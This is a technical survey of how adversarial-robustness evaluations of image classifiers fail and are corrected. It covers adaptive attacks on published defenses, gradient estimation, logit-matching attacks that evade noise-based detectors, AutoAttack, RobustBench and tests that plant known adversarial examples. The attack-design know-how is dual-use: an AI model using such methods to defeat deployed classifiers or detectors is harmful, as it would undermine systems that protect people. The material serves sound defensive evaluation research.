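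Suppose a layer outputs 0.90, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.20, and $k$ is 2. The next layer receives 0.90, 0.51, 0 and 0. If a tiny change to the image raises the third value to 0.52, the next layer receives 0.90, 0, 0.52 and 0. This replaces one active unit with another and can cause even larger changes in later layers.

Xiao and colleagues expected BPDA to fail against their defense because they knew of no smooth function that could stand in for k-WTA, and they argued that any approximation's errors would build up from layer to layer. On CIFAR-10, at a perturbation limit of 0.031, they reported 13.1% robust accuracy for a normally trained k-WTA network, compared with 0% for the same network with ReLU. With adversarial training, the figures were 50.7% and 43.6%. Tramèr and colleagues give the 50.7% figure as 50.0%.

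The designers also checked for a warning sign from 2018, black-box attacks that beat white-box ones, and did not find it. But this check is informative only if the black-box attack is strong, and they used only transfer attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues say typically succeed less than half the time. Such attacks can rarely disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), a later study that tested the same defense, also describes the transfer attack as weak and notes that it was not adaptive.

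Tramèr and colleagues first ran PGD for 400 steps, where the designers had used 20 to 40. The loss fluctuated wildly, and the attack seemed to find adversarial examples only by chance. The researchers then plotted how the network's output changed as they altered the image along a random direction by at most 0.1%. The curve was roughly flat over tiny stretches, with sudden jumps between them. A gradient gives only the slope within one stretch, but the jumps account for most of the change.

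A function of one variable shows how badly this can mislead an attacker. Let

$$f(x) = 3\lfloor x \rfloor - (x - \lfloor x \rfloor)$$

where $\lfloor x \rfloor$ is $x$ rounded down to a whole number. Between whole numbers the function falls with a slope of −1, and at each whole number it jumps up by 4, so overall it rises by 3 per unit. Its gradient is −1 wherever it exists, and an attacker trying to increase $f$ would always move the wrong way. Comparing the values one unit to either side gives the right direction:

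$$\frac{f(x+1) - f(x-1)}{2} = 3$$

For an image, the attacker can make the same comparison with random noise. A standard estimate from $M$ noisy copies, in pairs with opposite noise $\delta_j$ and $-\delta_j$, is

$$g(x) = \frac{1}{M\sigma^2} \sum_{j=1}^{M/2} \big(L(x+\delta_j, y) - L(x-\delta_j, y)\big)\,\delta_j$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Directions that raise the loss get a positive weight and directions that lower it get a negative one. The result approximates the gradient of the loss averaged over a neighborhood, which is smooth even though the loss itself is not.

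The published version of the paper by Tramèr and colleagues describes this kind of comparison, known as finite differences, but the formula in their longer version averages the gradients at the noisy points. The two methods agree for continuous functions but can differ when the function has jumps. For the function above, averaging the gradient over any number of points still gives −1.

The researchers used 20,000 perturbations per step, with noise about as large as the attack's limit, and ran PGD for 100 steps. Accuracy fell to 0% for the normally trained network and 0.16% for the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training without k-WTA had kept 43.6% accuracy in the designers' own tests, so adding k-WTA apparently removed nearly all the robustness that this training provides alone.

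Others can reuse this attack without repeating the diagnosis that led to it. *Defeating Noisy Gradients*, a tutorial for the SecML-Torch attack library, offers the averaging step as a ready-made component. In its demonstration on only five images, accuracy was 60% under the library's ordinary PGD and 20% under the averaged version.

### The Odds are Odd

The researchers kept the usual loss and repaired its gradient to attack k-WTA, but they had to replace the loss itself to attack a detector called *The Odds are Odd* (Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann, 2019). The detector is based on the observation that common adversarial examples are fragile. Adding random noise to one tends to shift the network's logits, the class scores it computes before turning them into probabilities, back toward the correct class. The logits of a clean image change much less.

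Let $z(x)_i$ be the logit of class $i$, $y$ the class the network predicts, and $\delta$ the random noise. Leaving out a normalization step, the detector computes a score for every other class $i$, which Tramèr and colleagues split into two terms:

$$\bar{\Delta}_{y,i}(x) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[z(x+\delta)_i - z(x+\delta)_y\big]}_{s_1} + \underbrace{z(x)_y - z(x)_i}_{s_2}$$

The term $s_2$ is the predicted class's lead over class $i$ without noise, and $s_1$ is the negative of its average lead with noise. Their sum is how much noise shrinks the lead on average. The detector rejects the input if this sum exceeds a threshold for any class.

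Roth and colleagues reported that the detector caught 99% of ordinary PGD attacks on CIFAR-10. They also tested an attacker who knew about the defense and averaged the PGD loss over 100 noisy copies of the image, a method taken from an earlier attack on a different randomized detector. The detector still caught 71.4% of these attacks, while wrongly flagging 4.5% of clean images.

The two terms explain why each of these attacks failed. The numbers below are invented for illustration, with a detection threshold of 3.

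| Input | Lead without noise ($s_2$) | Lead with noise ($-s_1$) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| PGD | 30 | 20 | 10 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1 | −4 | 5 |
| PGD averaged over noise | 30 | 25 | 5 |
| Logits matched to a clean image | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Matched logits, averaged over noise | 8 | 7 | 1 |

PGD keeps increasing the network's confidence in the wrong class, which makes $s_2$ abnormally large. The Carlini–Wagner attack minimizes the change needed to cause a misclassification, so it stops just past the boundary between classes. That keeps $s_2$ small, but noise easily pushes the image back across the boundary, which makes $s_1$ large. Averaging PGD over noise lowers $s_1$ but does not limit $s_2$.

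A successful attack has to keep both the confidence and the resistance to noise at ordinary levels. Tramèr and colleagues therefore picked a clean image $x_t$ from another class and searched for an adversarial example $x'$ with nearly the same logits, by minimizing

$$\lVert z(x') - z(x_t) \rVert_2^2$$

This attack always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of the images it produced. A version of the detector that used ten sources of noise, and needed more computation, caught 10%. The designers had been right to use averaging but had applied it to the wrong loss. When the researchers averaged the new loss over the noise, detection fell to 0%, below the rate at which the detector flagged clean images.

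Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran (2019), in *Are Odds Really Odd?*, had independently developed a very similar attack, which imitates the average logits of clean images with and without noise. They tested it at four noise levels, with the detector set to flag 1% of clean images. Depending on the noise level, the detector caught 3.6% to 77.6% of attacks that only averaged over noise, but at most 0.3% of the imitations. A new detector trained on the imitations caught 62.7% of them while flagging 5% of clean images, but it caught only 1.7% of examples from an attack aimed at it.

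Hosseini and colleagues treat their attack as an instance of a general method, which is to find the property a detector measures and make adversarial examples resemble clean inputs in that respect. Two groups working separately arrived at nearly the same attack by studying the same test. At least in this case, finding the right loss seems to have depended more on analysis that others could repeat than on inspiration.

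### Searching along a line

Another detector, Turning a Weakness into a Strength, checks that the network's prediction stays stable under noise and that an attack can change it within a few steps. Clean images usually pass both checks, but a very confident adversarial example passes the first and fails the second. The designers attacked their detector with a sum of four loss terms, two of which were not differentiable.

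In one setting, PGD had succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% of the time with another standard loss. The two usually differ by a few percentage points at most, so Tramèr and colleagues inspected the code. They found that the designers' version of PGD left out the sign function, which made its steps tiny whenever the gradient was small.

The researchers then dropped the combined loss. They used standard PGD to make a confident adversarial example $x'$ from the original image $x$, and considered the points on the line between them:

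$$x_\alpha = \alpha x' + (1-\alpha)x$$

Points near $x'$ are stable under noise but too far from the boundary between classes, while points just past the boundary are close enough to it but unstable under noise. A binary search looks for a point in between that passes both checks, and if it finds none, the attacker starts again with a new $x'$. The attack reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 0% with nothing detected, and it did not require differentiating through the detector. It depended on noticing that moving along the line toward the boundary makes one check easier to pass and the other harder.

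### What the attackers had to work out

The table groups the thirteen attacks by how much they depended on understanding the defense. Some needed only better settings, some applied a known remedy to the right part of the defense, and the rest needed an objective or search written for that defense. The boundaries between groups are a matter of judgment. Percentages are robust accuracy unless otherwise noted.

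| Defense | Effect of the attack | What the attackers changed | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble Diversity | 48% to 0% | longer runs, repeats, one different attack | settings |
| k-Winners-Take-All | 50.0% to 0.16% | estimated gradients over a neighborhood | known remedy |
| Sparse Fourier Transform | no better than undefended | attacked compression and classifier together | known remedy |
| Error Correcting Codes | 57% to under 5% | removed numerically unstable steps | known remedy |
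| EMPIR | to 1.5% | attacked the average of three networks | known remedy |
| Mixup Inference | 57% to 43.9% | averaged gradients at every step | known remedy |
| ME-Net | 35% to 15% | added EOT to BPDA | known remedy |
| Rethinking Cross-Entropy | to under 0.5% | aimed at the target vector for each class | new objective |
| The Odds are Odd | detection 71.4% to 0% | matched a clean image's logits | new objective |
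| Generative Classifiers | to 1% | matched a clean image's internal features | new objective |
| Temporal Dependency | 100% attack success | fooled full and partial speech transcripts together | new objective |
| Asymmetrical Adversarial Training | 55% to 37% | maximized one wrong class's lead | new objective |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | to 0%, none detected | searched between two images | new search |

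Even known remedies had to be applied in the right place. Mixup Inference blends the input with other images and averages the network's outputs. Its designers tried attacking it by averaging finished adversarial examples from separate failed attacks. Tramèr and colleagues instead averaged the gradients at each step of the attack, which brought accuracy close to the 42.5% of the same model without the defense. A written instruction to average over the defense's randomness would have covered both methods, so it would have to specify what to average and when.

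For the last six defenses, the attackers had to identify what each defense measured and turn that into something they could optimize or search for. There were regularities here too. Matching the internal values of a clean input from another class worked against both The Odds are Odd and Generative Classifiers, although the attackers still had to choose which values to match. The researchers leave it as an exercise to find out whether this also defeats Turning a Weakness into a Strength.

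They also had to decide when to stop. After reducing the accuracy of Asymmetrical Adversarial Training to 37%, they argued that much further progress was unlikely. The defense and the attack were both simple, they saw no sign of masked gradients, and doubling the steps and restarting ten times lowered accuracy by only one more percentage point.

### From "no single strategy" to "cannot be automated"

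The thirteen attacks support the researchers' claims that existing tools were enough and that the errors were mainly methodological. Carlini writes that the defenses failed in basically the same way as earlier ones, even though their designers had often argued at length that masked gradients were not to blame.

Tramèr and colleagues go further and write that no automated tool will be able to evaluate a defense comprehensively, "no matter how sophisticated". Their main support is that no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defenses. But a program could examine each defense and choose a strategy for it, as the researchers did. They showed that each of the thirteen defenses has a strategy that breaks it, but not whether a program could find the right strategy for a given defense.

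The way Tramèr and colleagues chose the defenses weakens the inference further. They left out defenses that seemed likely to fail in the same situations as ones they already had, so it is unsurprising that the remaining thirteen needed different attacks. In the abstract they first posted, in February 2020, they wrote that they chose the defenses for "illustrative and pedagogical purposes", and they did not mention automation. A sample chosen for variety is good for teaching, but it can't show what share of all defenses would need an attack designed by hand.

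The researchers also offer an informal "no-free-lunch theorem", which makes the same point as the cipher example: for any proposed attack, someone can build a defense that stops it without being robust. This is a reason not to rely on any fixed set of attacks, but its implications for a program that reads the defense and designs a new attack are less clear. A designer who knew the program could perhaps build a weak defense that it would fail to break, but a designer who knew a particular expert's habits might also be able to build one that the expert would fail to break.

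Reviewers of the paper by Tramèr and colleagues noticed part of this gap. One noted that several defenses had fallen to PGD with better settings, and asked how many of the thirteen required a careful adaptive attack. Another asked whether the failures could be turned into several automated strategies, and why black-box attacks that query the model would not defeat all the defenses. Randomization may be one reason they would not. ME-Net's designers had tried two such attacks, and both do poorly against randomized defenses. An attack on a detector also needs an objective that includes evading the detector.

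The best direct evidence for the claim is that AutoAttack, a fixed set of automated attacks, only partly broke two defenses that the researchers broke completely. They add that such tools don't directly apply to many of the thirteen defenses, including the detectors. This is good evidence about the tools of 2020, but it doesn't show that more sophisticated tools would have the same limits.

There was also a practical reason to want automation. Carlini reports that the thirteen attacks took four researchers two months, while each major conference was receiving between 50 and 100 new defenses. Designers had little incentive to break their own defenses, since the negative result would be hard to publish. Under these conditions, a program could be useful without matching the best attackers, as long as it found failures that designers and reviewers were missing.

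## AutoAttack: a fixed set of attacks for every image classifier

Croce and Hein built a program of this kind, AutoAttack, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020). It runs the same four attacks with the same settings on every image classifier. They had noticed that even papers that tried to follow the 2019 checklist could evaluate their defenses poorly, and they thought this was because someone had to tune every existing protocol for each new defense. They offered AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defenses and did not claim that it was the strongest possible attack.

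### The four attacks

AutoAttack runs its attacks in sequence, and each one runs only on the images where the earlier ones failed. An image therefore counts as robust in the final figure only if every attack fails on it.

The first two attacks are versions of PGD called Auto-PGD (APGD). One maximizes cross-entropy, and the other maximizes a new loss, explained below, and targets each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes in turn (all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10). The third attack, FAB, also uses gradients, but to search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification. The fourth, Square Attack, changes randomly placed square patches of the image without using gradients and keeps the changes that improve its loss, for up to 5,000 queries.

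### Choosing the step size automatically

In ordinary PGD, the evaluator chooses the step size, and a bad choice can make a weak model look robust, as it did for the Ensemble Diversity defense.

APGD takes large steps early to explore the permitted range, then smaller ones to refine the best result. The step size starts at $2\epsilon$, wide enough to cross the whole range, and is halved when progress stalls. In a run of 100 steps, APGD checks progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss has not improved since. After each halving, the search resumes from the best image found so far.

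The only setting left to choose in APGD is the number of steps. Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of PGD on 43 models, using cross-entropy for every attack. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 models, and most of the exceptions were defenses that masked their gradients.

### The DLR loss

Cross-entropy has a weakness that no step size can fix. If $z_i$ is the logit of class $i$ and $p_i$ its probability, the gradient of the loss is

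$$\nabla_x \mathrm{CE}(x,y) = (p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i$$

Suppose a model gives three classes logits of 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct. Its probability is about 87%, and the gradient is usable. Multiplying every logit by 100 changes none of the model's decisions, but the first probability now rounds to exactly 1 and the others to 0, so every term in the gradient becomes zero.

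Croce and Hein's replacement is the difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x,y) = \frac{\max_{j \neq y} z_j - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest logits. In the example, the loss is $(3-5)/(5-1) = -0.5$. With the larger logits it is $-200/400$, which is again −0.5, because the factor of 100 cancels. Adding a constant to every logit also leaves the loss unchanged. The loss is positive only when the model misclassifies the image, so it also meets Tramèr and colleagues' requirement of consistency. AutoAttack uses a version that replaces the highest-scoring wrong class with a chosen target and slightly changes the denominator.

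Masking of this kind occurred in published defenses. Controlling Neural Level Sets had 81.3% accuracy on unaltered images and 79.7% under APGD with cross-entropy, but only 41.2% under APGD with the DLR loss. One version of Rethinking Cross-Entropy had 89.5% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy and 0% with the DLR loss. Tramèr and colleagues had written a new objective by hand to break that defense, so at least one of the thirteen defenses they examined could be broken without a handwritten objective.

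### Re-testing published models

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from recent papers. For all but one, it found lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported. The drop was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. For the exception, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, and the model's designers had used an attack with 180 restarts that needed much more computation. Even for the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy fell from 47.0% to 44.0%.

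They also tested nine randomized models with a variant of AutoAttack that averages gradients over 20 random draws. All nine scored lower than reported, seven of them by more than 10 points.

Each of the four attacks, used alone, would have overestimated the robustness of at least one model. On the model where it did worst, APGD with cross-entropy left accuracy 89 percentage points higher than the best of the four attacks did. The corresponding gap was 70 points for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and under 12 for APGD with the DLR loss.

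These results are strong evidence that adaptive robustness evaluation can be written down as a procedure. The program had no information about how any of the defenses worked, yet it corrected nearly every published figure. However, many of the models used adversarial training, which gives an attacker little to adapt to.

### RobustBench and its restrictions

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, made AutoAttack the default test for a public leaderboard. The organizers run it themselves on models that designers submit. They accept a defense only if it meets three conditions:

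- Its gradients are generally not zero. Otherwise the attacker needs a technique such as BPDA, which the organizers think can hardly be standardized.
- It gives the same output every time for the same image. Averaging over randomness often works but not always, and if the answer varies, robust accuracy itself has a different meaning.
- It does not run an optimization loop while classifying. Computing gradients through such a loop is difficult or very expensive, and attackers usually have to write a loss by hand.

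Croce and colleagues excluded some defenses to keep their test reliable. In the project's FAQ, they argue that one can mostly estimate robustness without adaptive attacks, but only by restricting the models.

Meeting the conditions does not guarantee a correct figure. AutoAttack reduced the k-Winners-Take-All defense's accuracy to 18.5%, with Square Attack beating the gradient attacks by more than 10 points. The organizers recognized this as the warning sign from 2018. They ran Square Attack 30 times instead of once, and accuracy fell to 7.4%. They then added an automatic warning to AutoAttack for cases where Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks.

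The RobustBench leaderboard also accepts outside evaluations, so experts can correct the results of its fixed procedure. If anyone finds a stronger attack on a listed model, the leaderboard shows the lower robust accuracy in a "best known" column beside AutoAttack's figure and ranks the model by the lower number.

### Defenses that adapt at test time

The third condition excludes defenses that run an optimization for each image they classify. Some "purify" the image first, and others adjust the network's internal values. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, attacked nine of these defenses and found that the papers proposing them had all overestimated robustness. The table compares six of them with the same models without the test-time step, all on CIFAR-10 with a limit of 8/255.

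| Test-time step | Reported | Re-measured | Without the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural differential-equation layer | 57.8% | 52.2% | 53.9% |
| Purification by image structure | 63.8% | 58.4% | 59.4% |
| Purification by a discriminator | 52.7% | 43.8% | 49.3% |
| Raising the model's own confidence | 79.2% | 66.6% | 66.6% |
| Purification by a self-supervised task | 51.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Purification by a generative model | 69.7% | 33.7% | 0.0% |

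Four of the nine defenses made the underlying model less robust. They also made classification between 2 and 518 times slower.

Some of the designers overestimated their defenses' robustness because they tested them largely on images that AutoAttack had left unaltered. They had run AutoAttack on the underlying model and then tried the resulting images on the full defense. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails. The underlying models were already fairly robust, so most of the "adversarial" images were clean. For the differential-equation layer, such a transfer gave 60.9% accuracy. When Croce and colleagues instead transferred APGD's altered images, including the unsuccessful ones, accuracy fell to 52.2%.

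The most effective attack differed between defenses, though the parts came from earlier work. Croce and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is finding the right setup for each case. Later programs were designed to automate this search. Croce and colleagues also added six steps for these defenses to the 2019 checklist. Most of the steps, such as transferring failed attacks instead of clean images, can be followed as written, but the last is to try to build an attack specific to the defense.

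### Ensemble everything everywhere

In 2024, "Ensemble everything everywhere" proposed a defense and supported it partly with an AutoAttack result. The defense makes noisy copies of an image at several resolutions, takes predictions from several layers of the network, and combines them with a rule called CrossMax. CrossMax adjusts the scores so that no single layer or class dominates, then takes each class's third-highest score instead of the average. The paper claimed 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

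In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) trained the defense with its released code and attacked 100 test images, adding one change at a time.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy that averages instead of using CrossMax, then transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
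| The same, averaged over the randomness | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with more averaging, other step counts and another loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Plain PGD with more steps already beat AutoAttack, probably because the extra steps helped with the defense's randomness. Only replacing CrossMax required understanding this defense's design. The other changes were known remedies or better settings, which a longer written procedure could have included.

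The RobustBench leaderboard would have excluded this defense because it is randomized, so the designers used AutoAttack outside the conditions its creators set for the leaderboard. The 61.8% figure alone does not show this.

In the first version of the re-evaluation, the tailored attack had a bug that allowed changes ten times larger than the limit, which made the results wrong. Stanislav Fort, one of the defense's designers, found the mistake. Zhang and colleagues now recommend saving the altered images and checking them with a separate script. A fixed suite like AutoAttack has an advantage here because many people have used and inspected its code, whereas custom attack code is new each time.

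### When a fixed suite works

AutoAttack requires a numerical limit on the change to an image, because all four of its attacks search within that limit or measure distance against it. This is one reason the method does not apply directly to language models. *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (2026) states that standardized attacks have largely solved the problem for image classifiers and reports no equivalent for jailbreaks.

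It also requires usable gradients, which an evaluator can't always confirm from a model's design. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes strong gradient masking in fully differentiable models. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports a similar problem with classifiers that read marks on ballots. When APGD and other iterative attacks used cross-entropy loss, they failed to reduce one network's accuracy to zero, even when they could change every pixel completely. The researchers discovered the problem through this sanity test and then refined APGD.

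Square Attack is AutoAttack's main protection against masked gradients. *Less is More?* (Melis, Scionis and colleagues, 2025) measured what each of the four attacks contributes. On three ordinary robust models, the two versions of APGD found essentially every adversarial example that the full suite found. Adding FAB and Square Attack raised the number of queries per image for one of these models from 1,440 to 6,683. On a fourth model, with masked gradients, Square Attack raised the success rate from 75.6% to 86.5%. Melis and colleagues question whether the extra queries are worthwhile for ordinary models. But an evaluator who drops Square Attack must already know that the gradients are sound, and loses the automatic warning.

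### Designing against a known test

Designers have known since 2020 which four attacks their models will face. A dishonest designer could take a model that already resists Square Attack and add a rounding step to disable the other three. Honest designers can also end up with a model whose score is too high if they try many variants and keep the one that scores best, because this favors variants whose weaknesses AutoAttack misses. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues cite this "overadaptation" as a reason for inviting outside attacks.

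For conventional adversarially trained models on RobustBench's current main CIFAR-10 list, outside evaluations have lowered AutoAttack's figure by at most 0.13 points. The gaps are much larger for some models that add a special component to an existing network, which suggests that AutoAttack is more likely to overestimate the robustness of such models.

| Added component | AutoAttack | Best known | Original network, best known |
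|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the top-ranked network | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, on another network | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
| Stable Neural ODE | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |

In each row, the component appears to help under AutoAttack but hurts under a stronger attack. MeanSparse removes small variations in a network's internal features, and the stronger attack on it was APGD combined with BPDA. The leaderboard does not mark either MeanSparse result as potentially unreliable, so the automatic warning evidently missed the problem. The same reversal occurred on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list, where MeanSparse fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, just below the original network's 42.66%.

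For most models, the AutoAttack and "best known" figures are identical, but this may only mean that nobody has submitted a stronger attack. New entries have become scarce. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) counted 186 robust models across four RobustBench lists, and the 98 on the main CIFAR-10 list date from 2018 to 2024. Bunzel names MeanSparse as the most robust of those 98, at 75.28%, although the leaderboard ranks it second because of the adapted attack.

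## Tests that check whether the attack was good enough

An attack may fail because it was too weak, so some researchers have written procedures for checking whether it could have found a failure. The evaluator still designs the attack.

### Indicators of attack failure

*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) automates several of the sanity checks in the 2019 checklist. It describes six ways a gradient attack can fail. For each, it provides a test that a program can run to detect the failure, and a remedy.

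| Failure | What sets off the alarm | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered gradients | the gradient is zero or impossible to compute | BPDA |
| Noisy gradients | the loss varies by 10% or more very close to the image | EOT |
| Implementation error | the attack returns a failed image after passing through a successful one | return the best image found |
| No convergence | the last ten steps account for 1% or more of the progress | more or larger steps |
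| Non-adaptive attack | the image fools a stand-in model but not the real defense | a loss or stand-in that covers the whole defense |
| Unreachable misclassification | the attack fails even with no limit on the change | a different loss |

Two of the alarms need a formula. For noisy gradients, let $L_0$ be the loss at the image and $L_1, \dots, L_s$ the losses at $s = 100$ random points within 0.001 of it. The alarm sounds if the average relative difference is at least 0.1:

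$$V(x) = \min\left(\frac{1}{s}\sum_{i=1}^{s}\left|\frac{L_0 - L_i}{L_0}\right|,\ 1\right)$$

The average of $V$ was 0.41 for k-Winners-Take-All and 1.00 for a defense that randomly transforms its input. It was below 0.04 for the other seven models in the main experiment.

For convergence, let $\hat{L}^{(i)}$ be the best loss the attack has found by step $i$ of $n$. In this paper a lower loss means a stronger attack. The alarm sounds if

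$$D(x) = \frac{\big|\hat{L}^{(n)} - \hat{L}^{(n-10)}\big|}{\max_i \hat{L}^{(i)} - \min_i \hat{L}^{(i)}} \ge 0.01$$

If the best loss falls from 5.0 to 1.0 over the whole run and is 1.2 ten steps before the end, $D$ is 0.2/4.0, or 0.05, and the attack stopped too early. This calculation needs only the record of that run, while the checklist's doubling test requires a second, longer run. A ten-step attack is flagged whenever it makes any progress, because its last ten steps are the whole run.

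The evaluator checks ten images for the two gradient problems before running the full attack, since either problem would make the run pointless. After the run, the evaluator checks for the next three alarms, fixes any fault, and repeats the attack on the affected images. If none of these alarms goes off and the attack still fails, the evaluator tries it without a limit.

Many attacks return the last image they reach, even if an earlier one had already fooled the model. Pintor and colleagues found this implementation error in the PGD code of the four most widely used attack libraries.

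They tested the alarms on seven defenses with flawed evaluations, using 100 images for each.

| Defense | Main alarms | Original accuracy | After the remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | shattered, unreachable | 95% | 1% |
| k-Winners-Take-All | noisy, implementation, convergence, unreachable | 67% | 9% |
| Input transformations | noisy, implementation, convergence | 32% | 0% |
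| Ensemble Diversity | convergence, unreachable | 48% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | convergence, unreachable | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | shattered, non-adaptive | 74% | 1% |
| Deep Neural Rejection | convergence, unreachable | 75% | 3% |

The tests gave no warnings for two sound evaluations, one of an undefended network with 0% robust accuracy and one of an adversarially trained network with 48%. For k-Winners-Take-All, two tests still gave warnings at 9% robust accuracy. These warnings were correct, since Tramèr and colleagues had already broken such networks almost completely.

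These results somewhat overstate how well the method works. Other researchers had already shown that six of the seven evaluations were flawed, and Pintor and colleagues chose their two thresholds using the same nine models. The Deep Neural Rejection result is better evidence because nobody had broken that defense before.

The alarms may also sound when the published figure is nearly right. On six further defenses, five of them from RobustBench, attacks with no limit on perturbation size failed on two to ten images out of ten, and Pintor and colleagues call all six evaluations unreliable. But most of the five seem to be conventional adversarially trained models, for which outside attacks have barely lowered the robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack. The optimizer got stuck, but that may have made little difference to the results within the actual perturbation limit.

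Four of the remedies are close to instructions anyone could follow. The other two amount to changing the loss or the stand-in, and Pintor and colleagues concede that neither is easy to automate. Their program can therefore detect that an attack is not adaptive, but a person still has to adapt it.

### Planting an adversarial example

The alarms only detect symptoms that somebody has thought to look for. Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, instead give the attack a problem with a known answer. Three of the four researchers who wrote that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated" are among the authors. Their test works as follows:

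1. Take a clean image and generate 999 random variations of it within the limit $\epsilon$. Generate one more at a corner of the permitted range, where every pixel value changes by the full $\epsilon$.
2. Run all of these images through the defended network without its last layer, and record the resulting features.
3. Train a new last layer that assigns the corner image to class 1 and all the others to class 0. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip this image.
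4. Attach the new layer to the old network. The corner image is now an adversarial example for the clean image, by construction.
5. Run the original attack with its original settings, and record whether it finds any image in class 1.
6. Repeat this for 512 clean images. The attack passes if it succeeds on at least 95% of them.

The earlier layers are unchanged, so any gradient masking in them still hinders the attack. The researchers also scale the new layer's outputs to match the old layer's, because very large or small logits can make an attack fail.

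The planted problem might be so easy that any attack would solve it. To check this, the researchers also try about as many random images within the limit as the attack makes queries. They can make the problem harder by moving the boundary between the two classes closer to the planted image.

A simplified example shows how the test exposes a weak attack. Suppose the features are just the pixel values. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 of them, and each may change by up to 8 brightness levels. The new layer measures how far an image has moved toward the planted one:

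$$a = \frac{1}{3072}\sum_{j=1}^{3072} \frac{s_j\,\delta_j}{8}$$

Here $\delta_j$ is the change to value $j$, and $s_j$ is +1 or −1 depending on whether the planted image raises or lowers that value. The clean image has $a = 0$ and the planted image has $a = 1$. Let the boundary between the classes be at 0.9.

| Attack, starting from the clean image | Highest $a$ reached | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 200 random images | under 0.1 | fails |
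| PGD, 20 steps of 0.25 levels | 0.625 | fails |
| PGD, 75 steps of 0.25 levels | 1 | succeeds |

Random changes mostly cancel out, so random images stay near zero. The gradient gives PGD the right direction for every value, but 20 steps can move each value by only 5 of the 8 levels. A claim of 60% robust accuracy based on this attack would deserve little trust, because the attack misses an adversarial example that certainly exists.

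When a defense includes a detector, the attack has to pass two versions of the test. In the regular version, the planted image also has to get past the detector. An attack that ignores the detector might still pass this version, because the detector may rarely reject images in the new task. The inverted version therefore requires the attack to find an image that the detector rejects.

### Thirteen flawed evaluations

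Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defenses, six of which Tramèr and colleagues had also attacked. The original attacks on eleven of the thirteen failed the test. Nobody had yet broken two of these eleven, so the test gave new information about them.

One was a training method by Sarkar and colleagues, whose attack found the planted example only 4% of the time. The low score led the researchers to a bug in the evaluation code that let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. Fixing the bug and increasing the number of attack steps from 20 to 75 raised the score to 100% and cut the defense's robust accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less.

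The other was a detector by Yang and colleagues. Its designers' own attack ignored the detector, and scored 26% on the regular test and 63% on the inverted one. The researchers wrote an attack that also imitated the features of a normal image. The new attack scored 99% and reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the planted test. EMPIR's evaluation used a working attack but aimed it away from the class the model predicted, not away from the correct class. When the model was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The planted test can't reveal this mistake, because the new classifier always labels the clean image correctly. For Zhang and Wang's defense, random guessing solved more than 75% of the planted problems, so passing was only weak evidence that the attack was good enough.

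All thirteen original evaluations were flawed, so the experiment doesn't show how often the test would reject a sound one. The nearest substitutes for sound evaluations are the stronger attacks that broke the thirteen defenses. According to the paper's abstract, these attacks pass, but four of them failed. A better attack existed in at least one of those four cases. Against a defense by Mustafa and colleagues, an automatically tuned version of PGD left 8.16% accuracy and did worse as the researchers made the planted problem harder. The FAB attack left 0.71% accuracy and kept a perfect score.

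The evaluator must also choose how hard to make the problem. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack passes, then checking that random guessing does much worse, but they don't say how large the gap must be. A designer could ease the problem until a weak attack passed, so readers need to see the scores for both the attack and random guessing.

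### What a pass or a fail establishes

A failed attack is evidence of robustness only if the attack would probably have succeeded against a vulnerable model. Let $p$ be the probability that the attack finds an adversarial example for a given image when one exists. If none exists, the attack always fails. A failure therefore multiplies the odds that the image is safe by

$$\frac{P(\text{fails} \mid \text{none exists})}{P(\text{fails} \mid \text{one exists})} = \frac{1}{1-p}$$

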